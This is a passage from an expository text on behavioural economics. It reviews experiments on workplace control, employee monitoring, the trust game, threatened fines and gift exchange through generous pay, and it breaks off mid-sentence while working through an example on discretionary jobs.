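|---|---|---|---|
| It will work | +5.2% | 8 | 1 |
| It will not work | none | 2 | 3 |

Few managers quit, and the difference in sales between the two groups of stores is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. But if the pattern is real, a single average across the stores doesn't show where control does harm, which is what an employer most needs to know. The regional managers could tell, but the chain's policy gave them no power to act on what they knew.

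Removing a sign of distrust may explain the gain in sales better than saving time does. Every store that dropped the two checklists saved time, but only those where the regional manager had expected an improvement sold more. Sales also rose about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones, when time is presumably scarcer. However, the share of time saved was close to the gain in sales. Workers estimated that the checklists took about 70 minutes a week, or 3% of a typical 35-hour week.

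In a survey about six months into the trial, workers in stores without the checklists reported modestly higher trust between staff and headquarters (by 0.28 standard deviations) and commitment to their store (by 0.21). The chain had announced the change with a message saying that it trusted employees to do the essential tasks properly, so the trial cannot separate the effect of removing the checklists from the effect of the message. An employer who removes checklists without explanation might gain less.

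After the trial, the chain abolished the operational checklist everywhere but brought back the daily protocol, because some workers had found it useful. This fits the model, since workers could use the protocol to let the next shift know which bread had sold out, but signing a promise to smile had no such use. The chain had removed both checklists together, so it had no separate results for each and relied on what staff said about them.

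### Executives and electronic monitoring

Without a trial, researchers have to compare workers whose employers already monitor them to different degrees. Barkema's 1995 study of Dutch managers, described earlier, did this, so it shows only a correlation. It also measured working hours, which are a rough guide to what a senior manager achieves.

The trials raise a doubt about Frey's theory, which Barkema's results seemed to support, that control does most damage in personal relationships. The limit on Mechanical Turk came from an anonymous employer and the bakery checklists came from a distant headquarters, yet both seem to have done harm. Control can evidently do damage even when the two sides aren't close. Neither trial varied how well they knew each other, so closeness may still make the damage worse.

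Research on electronic monitoring, such as software that tracks clicks or takes screenshots, is much more extensive but mostly weaker. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling summarise three recent meta-analyses by Siegel and colleagues (2022), Ravid and colleagues (2023) and König (2025), each of which pools the results of many studies. None found that monitoring consistently improves performance, but they did find that it is associated with more stress.

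Monitoring can make a difference in particular settings even though it has no consistent effect on performance overall. It reduced theft in restaurants and increased lateness among students, and pooling results like these can produce an average near zero. Other reviews that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite link monitoring to better performance when it comes with feedback or has consequences, and to worse performance when tasks are difficult or monitoring is intense. The results in Kenya fit the first pattern, and those on Mechanical Turk fit the link with difficult tasks. In an online experiment by Mugerman and colleagues (2023), light control improved performance, but tightening it further made no difference.

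The finding on stress is more consistent, but it doesn't establish how much stress monitoring causes. Few studies follow employees over time, and many correlate monitoring with survey answers. Firms that track their staff closely may set harsher targets, which would be stressful even without the monitoring. If monitoring does cause stress, measuring output alone will miss part of the harm, because some employees will keep up their work until they leave.

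## Whether being trusted makes people trustworthy

Restricting or checking people sometimes makes them behave worse, but that doesn't mean trusting them makes them behave better. Agents in Zurich gave a trusting principal no more than agents gave when nobody had made a decision about them, while agents in Massachusetts gave more. In both places the principal showed trust only by not imposing a minimum. Economists usually study trust with a different game, in which the principal hands the agent money and hopes he will return some of it. The agent is trustworthy if he repays her even though he could keep everything.

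### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the game in 1995. The principal and the agent each start with $10. She can send him any part of hers, the experimenters triple what she sends, and he can return as much of the tripled sum as he likes. They play only once. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, part of an online handbook of experimental economics, the procedure kept everyone's choices completely anonymous.

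If she sends *s* dollars and he returns a fraction *r* of the tripled sum, she ends up with

$$10 - s + 3rs = 10 + (3r-1)s$$

Sending money therefore pays only if *r* is above one third. Suppose she sends all $10, so he has $40. If he returns $8, she loses $2. If he returns $10, she breaks even, and if he returns $20, they each finish with $20. A selfish agent returns nothing, so a selfish principal who foresees this sends nothing, and both keep their $10 when they could have had $20 each.

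In the original experiment, 30 of the 32 principals sent money, and the average was $5.16 (Futility Closet, *The Trust Game*, 2021). Agents returned $4.66 on average, about 30% of what they had received. *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) reports that nearly half of the agents returned more than the principal had sent, but others kept so much that principals lost slightly overall. Principals also lost money on average in many later experiments (Ashraf et al., *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, 2006). So people who send money must either expect too much back or have some reason other than profit.

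*Trust games*, a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin (2011), covers 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. Agents sent back less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenters multiplied the money by a smaller number. Hiding choices from the experimenters as well as from the other players made no significant difference, so agents don't seem to repay mainly to look good to researchers. A later meta-analysis by Van Den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness*, found that men sent slightly more than women but the sexes were about equally trustworthy.

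### Generous agents and grateful agents

An agent who returns money may simply be generous. If the principal sends $6, she has $4 left and he has $28. Suppose he is inequality-averse like the office cleaner, with a weight β on the gap between them. Each dollar he returns costs him $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so if β is above one half, he returns $12, which leaves each of them with $16. He would return the same amount if a computer had dealt out the $4 and the $28.

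The inequality-averse agent returns more when he has received more, because he always returns twice what the principal sent. Inequality aversion alone can therefore produce the pattern that researchers sometimes take as a sign of reciprocity. To show that trust itself makes a difference, an experiment must compare agents who have the same amount of money but got it in different ways.

James Cox designed such a comparison, which he describes in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (2000). He used three games, each with different participants. The first is the ordinary trust game. In the second, the agent cannot return anything, so any money the principal sends is a gift. EconPort explains that the difference between what principals send in these two games measures how much they send out of trust. In the third, the agent can return money, but the principal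 has made no decision, so the agent has nothing to reciprocate. The amount agents return in the trust game minus the amount they return in this one is the part due to reciprocity.

According to Ashraf and colleagues, Cox found that expected repayment explained only a modest share of the money principals sent, and reciprocity only a modest share of what agents returned. Generosity or a dislike of inequality explained most of the rest. The reciprocity may also be fragile. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the design with online workers. As principals, they again sent more when the agent could repay them, but as agents they did not return significantly more to a principal who had trusted them.

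This fits the Zurich result better than the Massachusetts one. If most repayment comes from people who would have shared their money anyway, an employer who trusts her staff and finds them honest has learned something about the people she hired but little about how her trust affected them.

### Living up to what someone expects

Cox's comparison shows whether agents respond to a principal's decision to send money, but not whether they respond to her confidence in them. Bacharach and colleagues call an agent trust-responsive if he repays a principal because he believes she trusts him to. They became interested in this through research on online commerce. If people respond to trust, a seller could become more honest just by learning that a buyer trusts him, which would be much cheaper than enforcing contracts or changing a culture.

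Trust responsiveness sounds like reciprocity, but the two can point in opposite directions. In an example that Bacharach and colleagues give, the principal knows of a business opportunity. She can make 100 from it by herself, or tell the agent, who can make 200. He can then return 150 and keep 50, or keep it all. Let *q* be the probability of repayment that he thinks she has in mind. Then he thinks that she expects to receive 150*q* and to leave him with 50*q* + 200(1 − *q*). A theory by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher measures her kindness by the difference between what she expects him to get and what she expects to get herself:

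$$50q + 200(1-q) - 150q = 200 - 300q$$

Her kindness is 50 if he thinks she saw an even chance that he would repay, but −70 if he thinks she was 90% sure he would, because she then told him in order to make money for herself. A purely reciprocal agent should therefore be less willing to repay the more he thinks she trusts him. Von Siemens met the same puzzle in the Zurich game. If agents are in fact more likely to repay when they think the principal is confident, something besides this kind of reciprocity must motivate them.

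Bacharach and colleagues asked principals how confident they were of repayment, gave agents evidence about that confidence, and then asked the agents how confident they thought the principals were. They report strong trust responsiveness, meaning that agents were more likely to repay when they thought the principal was confident they would. Agents also responded to whether the principal had been kind and whether she had needed to trust someone, but only in conjunction with trust responsiveness.

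However, beliefs are hard to interpret as evidence, because an agent who has already decided to repay may assume that the principal expected it. In that case, his intention produced his belief. Bacharach and colleagues accept that a correlation between the two is not enough to show that the belief caused the intention, so they gave agents outside evidence before asking about their beliefs.

Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, used the lost wallet game, a relative of the trust game in which the agent divides a sum of money that the principal has left to him. Participants first stated how much they would expect to get back. Reuben and colleagues then picked principals at random from those who expected less than $10 and those who expected more than $70, and told each agent directly what his principal expected. Agents who learned that their principals expected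 little behaved less trustworthily.

Nobody has restricted or threatened the agent here, so his reaction to the principal's low opinion is some of the most direct evidence for Luhmann's idea that distrust confirms itself. Reuben and colleagues attribute the reaction to guilt, since an agent has less reason to feel guilty about disappointing someone who expected nothing, but there are at least two other explanations. An agent who learns that his principal expects under $10 may conclude that most people return about that much, as a conformist would in Sliwka's model. Or he may suspect that she expects little because she would have kept the money herself, and see no reason to be generous to her.

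### Guilt and promises

The guilt explanation draws heavily on *Promises and Partnership*, in which Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let participants in a form of trust game send each other messages in their own words. They recorded the promises, the lies and what each player expected of the other. Promises made people more cooperative. They suggest that a promise raises the other person's expectations, and that the person who made it knows this and keeps his word to avoid the guilt of letting the other down. Economists call this motive guilt aversion. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested whether people had kept their promises only because the experimenters could see what they did. When the experimenters could not connect choices to individuals, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

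In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) ran an experiment to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. He found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises, which suggests that guilt about disappointing others is not the whole explanation. He concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake.

In the same year, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) reported results that pointed the other way in *Broken Promises*. They replaced the free messages with a ready-made promise that participants could either send or not. If people simply disliked breaking their word, this should have worked about as well as the free messages, but participants behaved much as they did when they could not communicate at all. Charness and Dufwenberg count this mainly in favour of guilt aversion, though they also found some sign that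 people dislike lying. But a ready-made promise may fail because readers don't believe it, so it raises no expectations, or because senders don't feel that they have really promised anything. The first explanation supports guilt aversion and the second supports Vanberg, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

If people are trustworthy mainly because they would feel guilty about disappointing others, an employer can improve an employee's behaviour by telling him that she expects a lot, but if they mainly honour their own promises, she needs him to make a commitment. Kessler and Leider's results give some support to the second approach, since in their experiment control made principals worse off only when the players had first agreed on what the agent would give.

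### Threatening a fine, or choosing not to

In the ordinary trust game, the principal has no means of control, so she can earn something from the agent only by trusting him. Her trust might mean more if she could have threatened him and chose not to. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) tested this in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* with 238 students, recruited in a lunch room at the University of Bonn, who made their decisions in polling booths.

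Each player started with 10 units. The principal chose how much to send the agent and named the amount she wanted back. In one of the game's two versions, she could also announce that the agent would lose 4 units if he returned less than she had asked for. The fine would not go to her, so it could benefit her only by changing what he did. The agent learned of all her decisions before making his own.

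A selfish agent who faces no fine returns nothing. If he faces one, he meets any request of up to 4 units, because refusing would cost him at least as much. A principal who believes everyone is selfish should therefore always threaten the fine. She can then send 2 units, ask for 4 back and finish with 12.

Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran the same game in Costa Rica with 126 students and 76 chief executives of coffee mills. Most of the executives took part at their industry's annual conference. Everyone played both versions, each time with a new partner. Each unit was worth $0.20 to the students and $2 to the executives, who earned $65 on average. The table shows the main results from both countries.

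| | | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Bonn | Units sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| | Share returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| | Principal's earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Students, Costa Rica | Units sent | 4.0 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| | Share returned | 32% | 35% | 53% |
| | Principal's earnings | 10.5 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| Executives, Costa Rica | Units sent | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
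| | Share returned | 44% | 33% | 61% |
| | Principal's earnings | 11.8 | 10.0 | 16.5 |

In all three groups, principals who could have threatened a fine but chose not to got back the largest share and earned the most. Fehr and List call this a hidden return of incentives, because a principal can get it only if she has a threat to give up. Executives returned significantly less when threatened than when no fine was available. Students in Costa Rica did not, so principals who threatened them only missed out on the larger return they would have got by choosing not to.

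The executives also sent more than the students and returned a larger share of what they received, which doesn't fit the idea that business selects for selfishness. But they were also older, richer and more often male, and they played for ten times as much money, so the gap may have little to do with running a company.

The principals in the last two columns chose their own condition, so they may have differed in other ways too, and they did send different amounts. Agents could respond only to the sum, the request and the threat, which were all they saw, but these three weren't varied separately. Fehr and Rockenbach tried to isolate the effect of the threat with a regression that holds the sum and the request constant, which suggests that a threat reduced repayment by about 4.6 units. A similar regression by Fehr and List, which holds only the sum constant, suggests that agents returned roughly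 4 to 6 units more to a principal who could have threatened a fine but didn't than to one who threatened it.

Comparing all the principals who had the option of a fine with all those who didn't is simpler and avoids the problem of self-selection. In Bonn, the option reduced principals' average earnings from 11.3 to 10.7 units. In Costa Rica, it raised them from 10.5 to 11.0 among students and from 11.8 to 12.6 among executives. So the power to threaten a fine added almost nothing to earnings on average, because the losses of principals who used it badly offset the gains of those who held back.

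### Why most principals threatened anyway

Two thirds of the principals in Bonn threatened the fine, as did 79% of the students and 61% of the executives in Costa Rica. They may not have known that the threat would backfire. To check this, Fehr and Rockenbach ran the game with another 50 pairs, first showing the principals two charts of what earlier agents had returned with and without the threat. About two thirds (34 of 50) still threatened the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that principals want to see cheats punished even if it costs the principals themselves money.

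Caution doesn't explain why principals threatened the fine. Unlike a required minimum, the fine did not guarantee the principal any return, and in the experiment with executives, principals' earnings varied more with the threat than without it.

The effect of threatening a fine also depended on how much the principal asked for. When each player starts with 10 units, returning two thirds of the tripled sum leaves them equal, so a principal who asks for more is demanding over half of the gains. In Bonn, agents who faced such a demand returned 60% of the tripled sum if the principal had waived the fine and only 22% if she had threatened it. When she asked for an equal split or less, they returned 43% if she had waived the fine and 35% if she had threatened it, and the difference was not significant. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that people resent sanctions mainly when someone uses them to enforce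 an unfair outcome. They point out that players in other games willingly fine free-riders for the good of a group, which increases cooperation.

The executives' results fit that account less well. The principals in that group asked for about two thirds on average whether or not they threatened a fine, yet the threat nearly halved the share that agents returned. Fair requests evidently did not prevent this drop, although some individual requests may have been greedy even though the average was fair.

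### A threat drawn from an envelope

Agents who return less under threat could be retaliating against the principal, or they could be trying to keep as much money as possible. Principals in Bonn who threatened the fine sent 6.8 units on average and asked for about two thirds of the tripled sum, or roughly 14 units. An agent who cares only about money would rather pay the 4-unit fine than return 14 units. The averages imply that about half of the threatened agents accepted the fine, and that at least half of those agents returned nothing.

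Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2008) separated the two explanations in *When punishment fails*, using a larger experiment at George Mason University in Virginia. Their 2005 working paper describes 149 pairs who played Fehr and Rockenbach's game with the fine available and another 117 in which chance decided who faced it. In the second group, the experimenters drew envelopes from a box in front of the agents, and half the agents then faced a fine of $4 if they returned less than the principal had requested. The principals did not learn about the fine until the game was over, and the agents knew this, so they could not reasonably take the threat as an insult or its absence as a kindness.

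The source of the threat made no detectable difference. Houser and colleagues concentrated on requests for an equal split or less, and there threatened agents returned about 32% of the tripled sum whether the threat came from the principal or from the envelope. The amount the principal had asked for did affect how much agents returned. The table combines both groups and counts a request as small if it was below $8, twice the fine.

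| | Returned nothing | Returned part of the request | Returned all of it or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request, no threat | 19% | 57% | 23% |
| Small request, threat | 22% | 8% | 69% |
| Large request, no threat | 25% | 51% | 25% |
| Large request, threat | 46% | 25% | 30% |

Most agents who faced no threat of a fine returned some but not all of what the principal wanted. Under threat, returning part of it made little sense, because an agent who fell short by a dollar paid the same fine as one who returned nothing. When the request was small, most threatened agents returned the full amount, and the average share returned rose from 26% without the threat to 43% with it. When the request was large, many threatened agents kept everything, and the average fell from about 30% to 22%, although that drop could be due to chance.

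Houser and colleagues think that a threat moves people from thinking ethically to thinking financially. After the game, agents who had faced no threat often said they had returned money to avoid feeling guilty, while threatened agents were much more likely to mention their earnings. This held even when the threat came from the envelope.

The results also cast doubt on the hidden return that Fehr and List found, because agents whose principal had waived the fine behaved much like agents whom the envelope had spared. But with 60 agents in the first group and 52 in the second, the difference in what they returned has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of that size. In Bonn, agents returned only 7 points more when the principal waived the fine than when no fine was available. The difference was 17 points among the executives and 21 among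 the Costa Rican students, which is harder to reconcile with Houser and colleagues' result, but those figures come from just 15 and 13 principals who waived the fine.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Fehr and Rockenbach found no significant harm from threats that came with fair requests either. Their large effect came from greedy requests, which only 45 of Houser and colleagues' principals made. In that small group, threats again reduced repayment, by about as much when they came from the envelope as when the principal chose them.

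In Falk and Kosfeld's game, by contrast, it mattered a great deal who imposed the restriction. This is probably because a low minimum gives a generous agent no reason to recalculate, whereas a fine does, whoever imposes it.

### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

If people weigh a penalty against the cost of complying, a small penalty may be worse than a large one or none. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, reached a similar conclusion by varying how reliably contracts were enforced. In their game, the principal decides whether to enter a contract, and the agent then decides whether to honour it. The experimenters, not the principal, set the chance that a breach was penalised.

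Agents honoured contracts when enforcement was strong, as economists would expect, but also when it was weak. They did so least when enforcement was medium. Bohnet and colleagues argue that weak enforcement makes principals careful about whom they deal with, so honesty is profitable and people's preferences gradually shift towards it. With medium enforcement, principals feel safe enough to enter contracts with anyone, but agents still gain by breaking them.

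That mechanism needs time and repeated dealings, whereas Houser and colleagues' agents played once and reacted immediately. Both results are still evidence against the half-measures that institutions often adopt. Houser and colleagues give the example of American broadcasting regulators, who issued only seven indecency fines in 2000, worth $48,000 in total. A broadcaster who gained more than that from offensive programmes could treat the fines as a running cost.

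### Trust that comes with money

In the trust game, a principal who trusts an agent also makes him richer. In Bonn, principals who waived the fine sent 1.9 units more on average, which gave the agent an extra 5.7. He might have been grateful for the principal's confidence or simply for the larger sum, and he would have felt the inequality between them more strongly. In Zurich, by contrast, the agent had 120 points whether or not the principal restricted him, so leaving him free gave him options but no money.

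A minimum limits how much a resentful agent can withhold, but an agent who faces a fine can still return nothing if he is willing to pay it. If the fine is too small for the amount demanded, the principal can therefore end up with less than she started with.

Most of the trust employers show is closer to the kind studied in Zurich. A manager who stops checking expense claims has not raised anyone's pay, so she should expect less in return than the trust game suggests.

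## Whether generous pay brings more effort

Higher pay is a more tangible kindness than fewer checks, and a worker can keep it even if he does nothing in return. Employers who offer it hope for what economists call gift exchange, in which the principal pays more than she has to, in advance, and the agent responds with effort that no contract could have forced from him. In the laboratory, agents often work harder when wages are generous, but in field trials a plain raise usually has a small effect on effort, which seldom covers the cost of the raise.

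Akerlof (1982), in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, gave economists the idea that generous pay brings more effort. His example was a group of young women who recorded payments at an American utility company. The sociologist George Homans had found that they exceeded the company's minimum standard by 15% on average, although most of them neither wanted nor expected promotion. Akerlof argued that effort depends on workers' shared sense of a fair day's work, which a firm can influence by paying more than the market requires. This would also explain why some people who want a job at the going wage can't find one. They might offer to work for less, but an employer who cut wages to hire them would lose the extra effort.

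### A market with too many sellers

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, tested whether generous pay brings more effort in a laboratory auction. Buyers called out prices, and a seller who accepted one then decided what quality to deliver. The buyers stood for employers, the price for a wage and the quality for effort. Buyers offered far more than the market-clearing price because they expected high quality in return, and on average they got it. After twelve rounds, prices were still well above the market-clearing level.

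The same researchers used a similar design five years later. In Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, a trade at price *p* and quality *q* gives the two sides

$$\text{seller: } p - f - c(q) \qquad\qquad \text{buyer: } (v - p)\,q$$

Here *f* is the seller's fixed cost, *c*(*q*) is the additional cost of quality and *v* is a constant that sets how much quality is worth to the buyer. A selfish seller always delivers the lowest quality. There are more sellers than buyers, so if everyone were selfish, competition would push the price down to *f*.

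Paying more is profitable only if quality rises steeply enough with the price. Suppose *v* is 120, *f* is 20 and the lowest quality is 0.1 (these numbers are invented). A buyer who pays 20 and gets the lowest quality earns 10 points. If she pays 60, she needs a quality of at least 0.17 to do as well. If she gets 0.4 for her 60, she earns 24, and paying 70 is more profitable only if quality then exceeds 0.48.

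In the 1998 experiment, quality rose steeply enough with price to make high prices profitable, and buyers offered more than twice the sellers' fixed cost. Kindness alone doesn't explain these offers, since the same buyers drove prices down towards that cost when the experimenters fixed the quality, so that sellers could no longer reward a high price.

Fehr, Goette and Zehnder review the laboratory evidence in *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market* and find that average effort rises with wages, but that some agents take the money and do the minimum. The pattern also holds when the stakes are high. In a similar experiment in Moscow, participants earned on average two to three times their monthly income, and many still repaid good offers.

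However, the design made it unusually cheap for buyers to be generous. In the example, a buyer who pays 60 instead of 20 and gets the lowest quality earns 6 points instead of 10. She loses only 4 points after raising the price by 40, because the formula multiplies the price by the quality. An ordinary employer who raised a wage by 40 and got nothing for it would lose all 40. Engelmann and Ortmann (2002), in *The Robustness of Laboratory Gift Exchange*, object to this and to how little it cost sellers to provide higher quality. In the 1993 experiment, an increase in quality could be worth up to twelve times as much to the buyer as it cost the seller. They also point out that when selfish people should choose the lowest possible quality, anyone who chooses a higher one through carelessness or confusion looks generous.

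### Raises, flasks and folded money

Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, tested gift exchange in two short jobs, entering data for a university library and raising money door to door for a research centre. Workers who got an unexpected raise did considerably more at first, about 20% more in the library. After a few hours they were working no harder than those who got no raise. The employer would have got more done for the same money by paying the ordinary wage.

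Cash may be the wrong gift for encouraging effort. For *The Currency of Reciprocity*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2011) hired people to catalogue books at a German university for three hours at €12 an hour. Some of them got an unexpected present worth €7, about a fifth of their pay. The table compares their output with that of 35 workers who got no present.

| Present | Workers | Change in output |
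|---|---|---|
| €7 in cash | 34 | +5% (not significant) |
| Thermos flask | 15 | +25% |
| Thermos flask with its price shown | 15 | +21% |
| Choice between the flask and €7 | 22 | +25% |
| €7, with the banknote folded into a shirt | 18 | +30% |

When 22 workers could choose between the flask and cash, 18 took the cash, yet the group worked as hard as those who simply received a flask. Wanting a flask therefore does not explain why workers responded to the gift. Kube and colleagues conclude that workers reciprocate the time and thought behind a present more than its price. Agents in the experiments on control also seemed to respond to the principal's attitude.

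Even so, the flask saved the employer little. It raised pay by 19% and output by 25%, so the cost of each catalogue entry fell by about 4%, before counting the time someone spent buying and wrapping the flasks. With plain cash, the cost rose by about 14%. The groups were also small, and folding banknotes into shirts every payday would be impractical.

Esteves-Sorenson (2018), in *Gift Exchange in the Workplace*, identified eight problems that could explain why earlier tests disagreed. Some could hide a real response, for example if raises were too small or workers were already tired or working as hard as possible. Others could create a false one, for example if workers tried harder because they hoped for another job, or if a higher wage attracted more able people. A field experiment designed to address all eight did not reproduce the initial boost that Gneezy and List had found. Another large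 trial, by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette, found a gain of about 4%.

### Working faster and staying longer

DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, argue that part of the disagreement arises because most trials measure how fast people work, and speed barely responds to anything, including money. They hired 446 people in Chicago to fill envelopes for charities in ten 20-minute batches, and varied the pay from batch to batch. Paying 20 cents an envelope instead of a flat fee increased output by only 12%.

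For the last two batches, some workers got $14 per batch instead of the usual $7, and others got $7 and a gift-wrapped flask. Neither gift had a significant effect. The trial was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 5.6% from the cash or 2% from the flask, far below the 25% that Kube and colleagues had found.

If speed is so hard to change, a large increase in output implies an enormous increase in goodwill. In DellaVigna and colleagues' model, a worker speeds up until the strain of filling one more envelope equals what he gains from it, which is his pay for that envelope plus a term *a* for his goodwill towards the employer. If he receives no pay per envelope and a gift raises his effort from *e*<sub>0</sub> to *e*<sub>1</sub>, his goodwill must have grown in the proportion

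$$\frac{a_1}{a_0} = \left(\frac{e_1}{e_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where γ measures how quickly the strain builds up. Their estimate of γ is 9.5, which means that a 10% rise in the reward for working adds only about 1% to output. If the same figure applied to cataloguing books, a 25% gain would mean that a €7 flask had made workers care about eight times as much. That is hard to believe, and chance probably exaggerated some of the early results.

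DellaVigna and colleagues therefore looked for a behavior that people change more easily. They hired another 300 people to do two hours of data entry for $60, paid them, and then asked whether they would stay for up to an hour longer. The cost in the table is the average amount per worker that each offer added to the employer's bill.

| Offer | Average extra minutes | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for staying | 2.5 | none |
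| 25 cents a minute | 15.6 | $3.90 |
| 50 cents a minute | 29.9 | $14.95 |
| No pay for staying, after a $15 gift | 8.1 | $15 |
| No pay for staying, after a $15 flask | 6.7 | $15 |
| No pay for staying, flask given before work began | 9.1 | $15 |

Here the gifts clearly led to more work, and the flask did no better than cash. But gifts were a very expensive way to get that work. For about $15, the employer could get 5.6 more minutes with a cash gift or 27.4 more with a wage. A third experiment, in which 2,000 online workers were asked to check addresses, had a similar result. Workers given a 40-cent gift checked 1.9 more addresses, worth at most 19 cents to the employer. Paying one cent per address led to 4.6 more and cost about 8 cents per worker.

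The model reconciles most of the findings on cash. Once DellaVigna and colleagues allow for how easily each kind of effort changes, the cash gifts' effects on goodwill in the three experiments are statistically indistinguishable. The flask is still a puzzle, because it had an effect on people asked to stay longer but none on those filling envelopes. The envelope workers did notice the gesture. In a short survey of the last 65 workers, 70% to 80% of those who got either present said it had made them happy, compared with 20% of those who got none. Asking for something specific may help, because grateful workers then know how to repay the gift. Englmaier and Leider (2012), in *Gift Exchange in the Lab*, similarly argue that gifts work better when workers can repay them.

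These experiments also suggest why people work when nobody makes them. Output was 10% higher when a charity was going to use the envelopes than in a training round, when workers knew the organisers would throw them away. Yet when a donor promised to double whatever the letters raised, output rose by a statistically insignificant 1.7%. If workers cared about the charity's income, doubling it should have made them work harder. DellaVigna and colleagues call the motive warm glow, a satisfaction from doing one's part that does not depend on how much the employer gains. They estimate that it was worth about 14 cents an envelope to the average worker. If they are right, employers already get a good deal of voluntary effort without paying extra, and a raise may not add much.

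### Whether people repay unkindness more reliably

Many economists believe that a pay cut does more harm than a raise does good. In a 2013 study, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe cut workers' pay without explanation, and output fell by 20%, a much larger change than their cash gift produced.

Engelmann and Ortmann found the same imbalance in the laboratory, where few workers rewarded generous employers but many punished stingy ones. In most of their sessions, the worker's pay grew with his effort up to a point, so even a selfish worker would choose more than the minimum. Workers could therefore do less than self-interest required, which was impossible in the classic design.

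Part of the reason may be that, for the same sacrifice, a worker can hurt the employer more than he can help him. In one version, a selfish employer should offer a wage of 20, and a selfish worker should then choose an effort of 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 3. The worker would give up 1 point by either lowering his effort to 1.2 or raising it to 2.0, but the employer would lose 24 points in the first case and gain only 8 in the second. Even a worker who felt gratitude and resentment equally strongly would therefore have a larger effect per point by punishing.

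Ordinary work is similar, because slowing down is easier than speeding up. With DellaVigna and colleagues' γ of 9.5, goodwill must grow more than fivefold to raise output by 20%, and shrink by 88% to lower it by 20%. A pay cut can therefore change output more than a raise does, even if workers feel no more strongly about the cut.

DellaVigna and colleagues did not find the imbalance. They paid some of their envelope fillers $3 instead of $7 for each of the last two batches, again without explanation. Output hardly changed, and the results rule out a fall of more than 4.4%. The workers noticed the cut, and many said they were unhappy or felt they had got less than they expected, but their resentment, like that of the agents in Vienna, did not make them work less hard.

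Perhaps the cut was not a serious enough breach. Pay had changed several times that day, and the schedule listed pay for the last two batches as still to be determined, so nobody had promised $7. People judge pay against what they think they are entitled to. In a survey that Fehr, Goette and Zehnder describe, most respondents thought it unfair for a firm to cut a current employee's wage because others would do the job for less, but acceptable to offer the lower wage to a replacement. The employer may also misjudge what counts as generous. In *Labor Contracts, Gift-Exchange and Reference Wages*, Bejarano, Corgnet and Gómez-Miñambres (2021) find that gift exchange weakens when the two sides disagree about what the normal wage is.

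Workers seem to react more strongly when an employer they know breaks an established expectation. Alexandre Mas found that police in New Jersey made fewer arrests after arbitrators rejected their pay demands. Fehr, Goette and Zehnder discuss several such cases and conclude that employees respond strongly to unfair treatment in continuing relationships. But employees who expect to negotiate again also have a selfish reason to retaliate, since retaliation may make the employer more careful next time. People probably do respond more reliably to unkindness than to kindness, but the evidence that they also feel it more deeply is weaker.

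### A wage, a fine or a promised bonus

The weakness of a generous wage is that the worker gets it before he has done anything. A 2007 experiment by Ernst Fehr, Alexander Klein and Klaus Schmidt compared this arrangement with two alternatives. Under a trust contract, the principal paid a generous wage in advance and hoped for effort. Under an incentive contract, she could threaten an enforceable fine for shirking. Under a bonus contract, she announced a bonus for good work but was free not to pay it. A selfish principal would never pay the bonus, so selfish agents who expected this would not work for it.

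Trust contracts did worse than incentive contracts, but bonus contracts did better than both, and most principals chose bonus contracts when they could. An example shows how an unenforceable promise might work better than either a gift or a threat. Suppose that hard work costs the agent 10 points and brings the principal 50, and that 40% of people are fair and the rest selfish. A payment of 30 for hard work leaves each side with 20.

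If the principal pays the 30 in advance, only the fair agents work. She receives 50 points from 40% of agents, an average of 20, so she loses 10. If she promises the 30 as a bonus, a selfish agent who can't tell whether she is fair expects 40% of 30, or 12 points. Working costs him only 10, so he works. Some fair agents may hold back because they hate being cheated. But even if none of them worked, the selfish 60% would bring a fair principal an average of 12 points after bonuses, and a selfish principal, who pays no bonus, would get 30.

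The advance wage relies on the agent's fairness, whereas the bonus relies on the principal's, gives selfish agents a reason to work, and lets the principal respond to what the agent did. A principal therefore doesn't have to choose between trusting people and controlling them. Under the bonus contract, agents were free to shirk and principals were free to cheat, but both could gain by behaving well.

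The bonus still works only if enough principals keep their word. If only 30% did, a selfish agent in the example would expect 9 points for work that costs him 10, so he would stop doing it.

### Good jobs for people with good records

Freedom, high pay and careful hiring may be profitable only when combined. In the 2012 experiment with Zurich students described earlier, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt let employers decide how much discretion to give workers. Discretion made effort more productive but also made shirking possible. Employers ended up offering two kinds of job, one with little discretion and low wages, and one with a lot of discretion, high wages and a substantial share of the gains. The better jobs were profitable only when employers could see how hard workers had worked before, and they became more common when employers had to compete for workers.

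The arithmetic behind this is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a tightly controlled job earns the employer 10 points whoever does it. A job with discretion costs her a wage of 30, and a fair worker then produces 60 while a selfish one produces 5. If *s* is the share of fair workers, she should prefer discretion when

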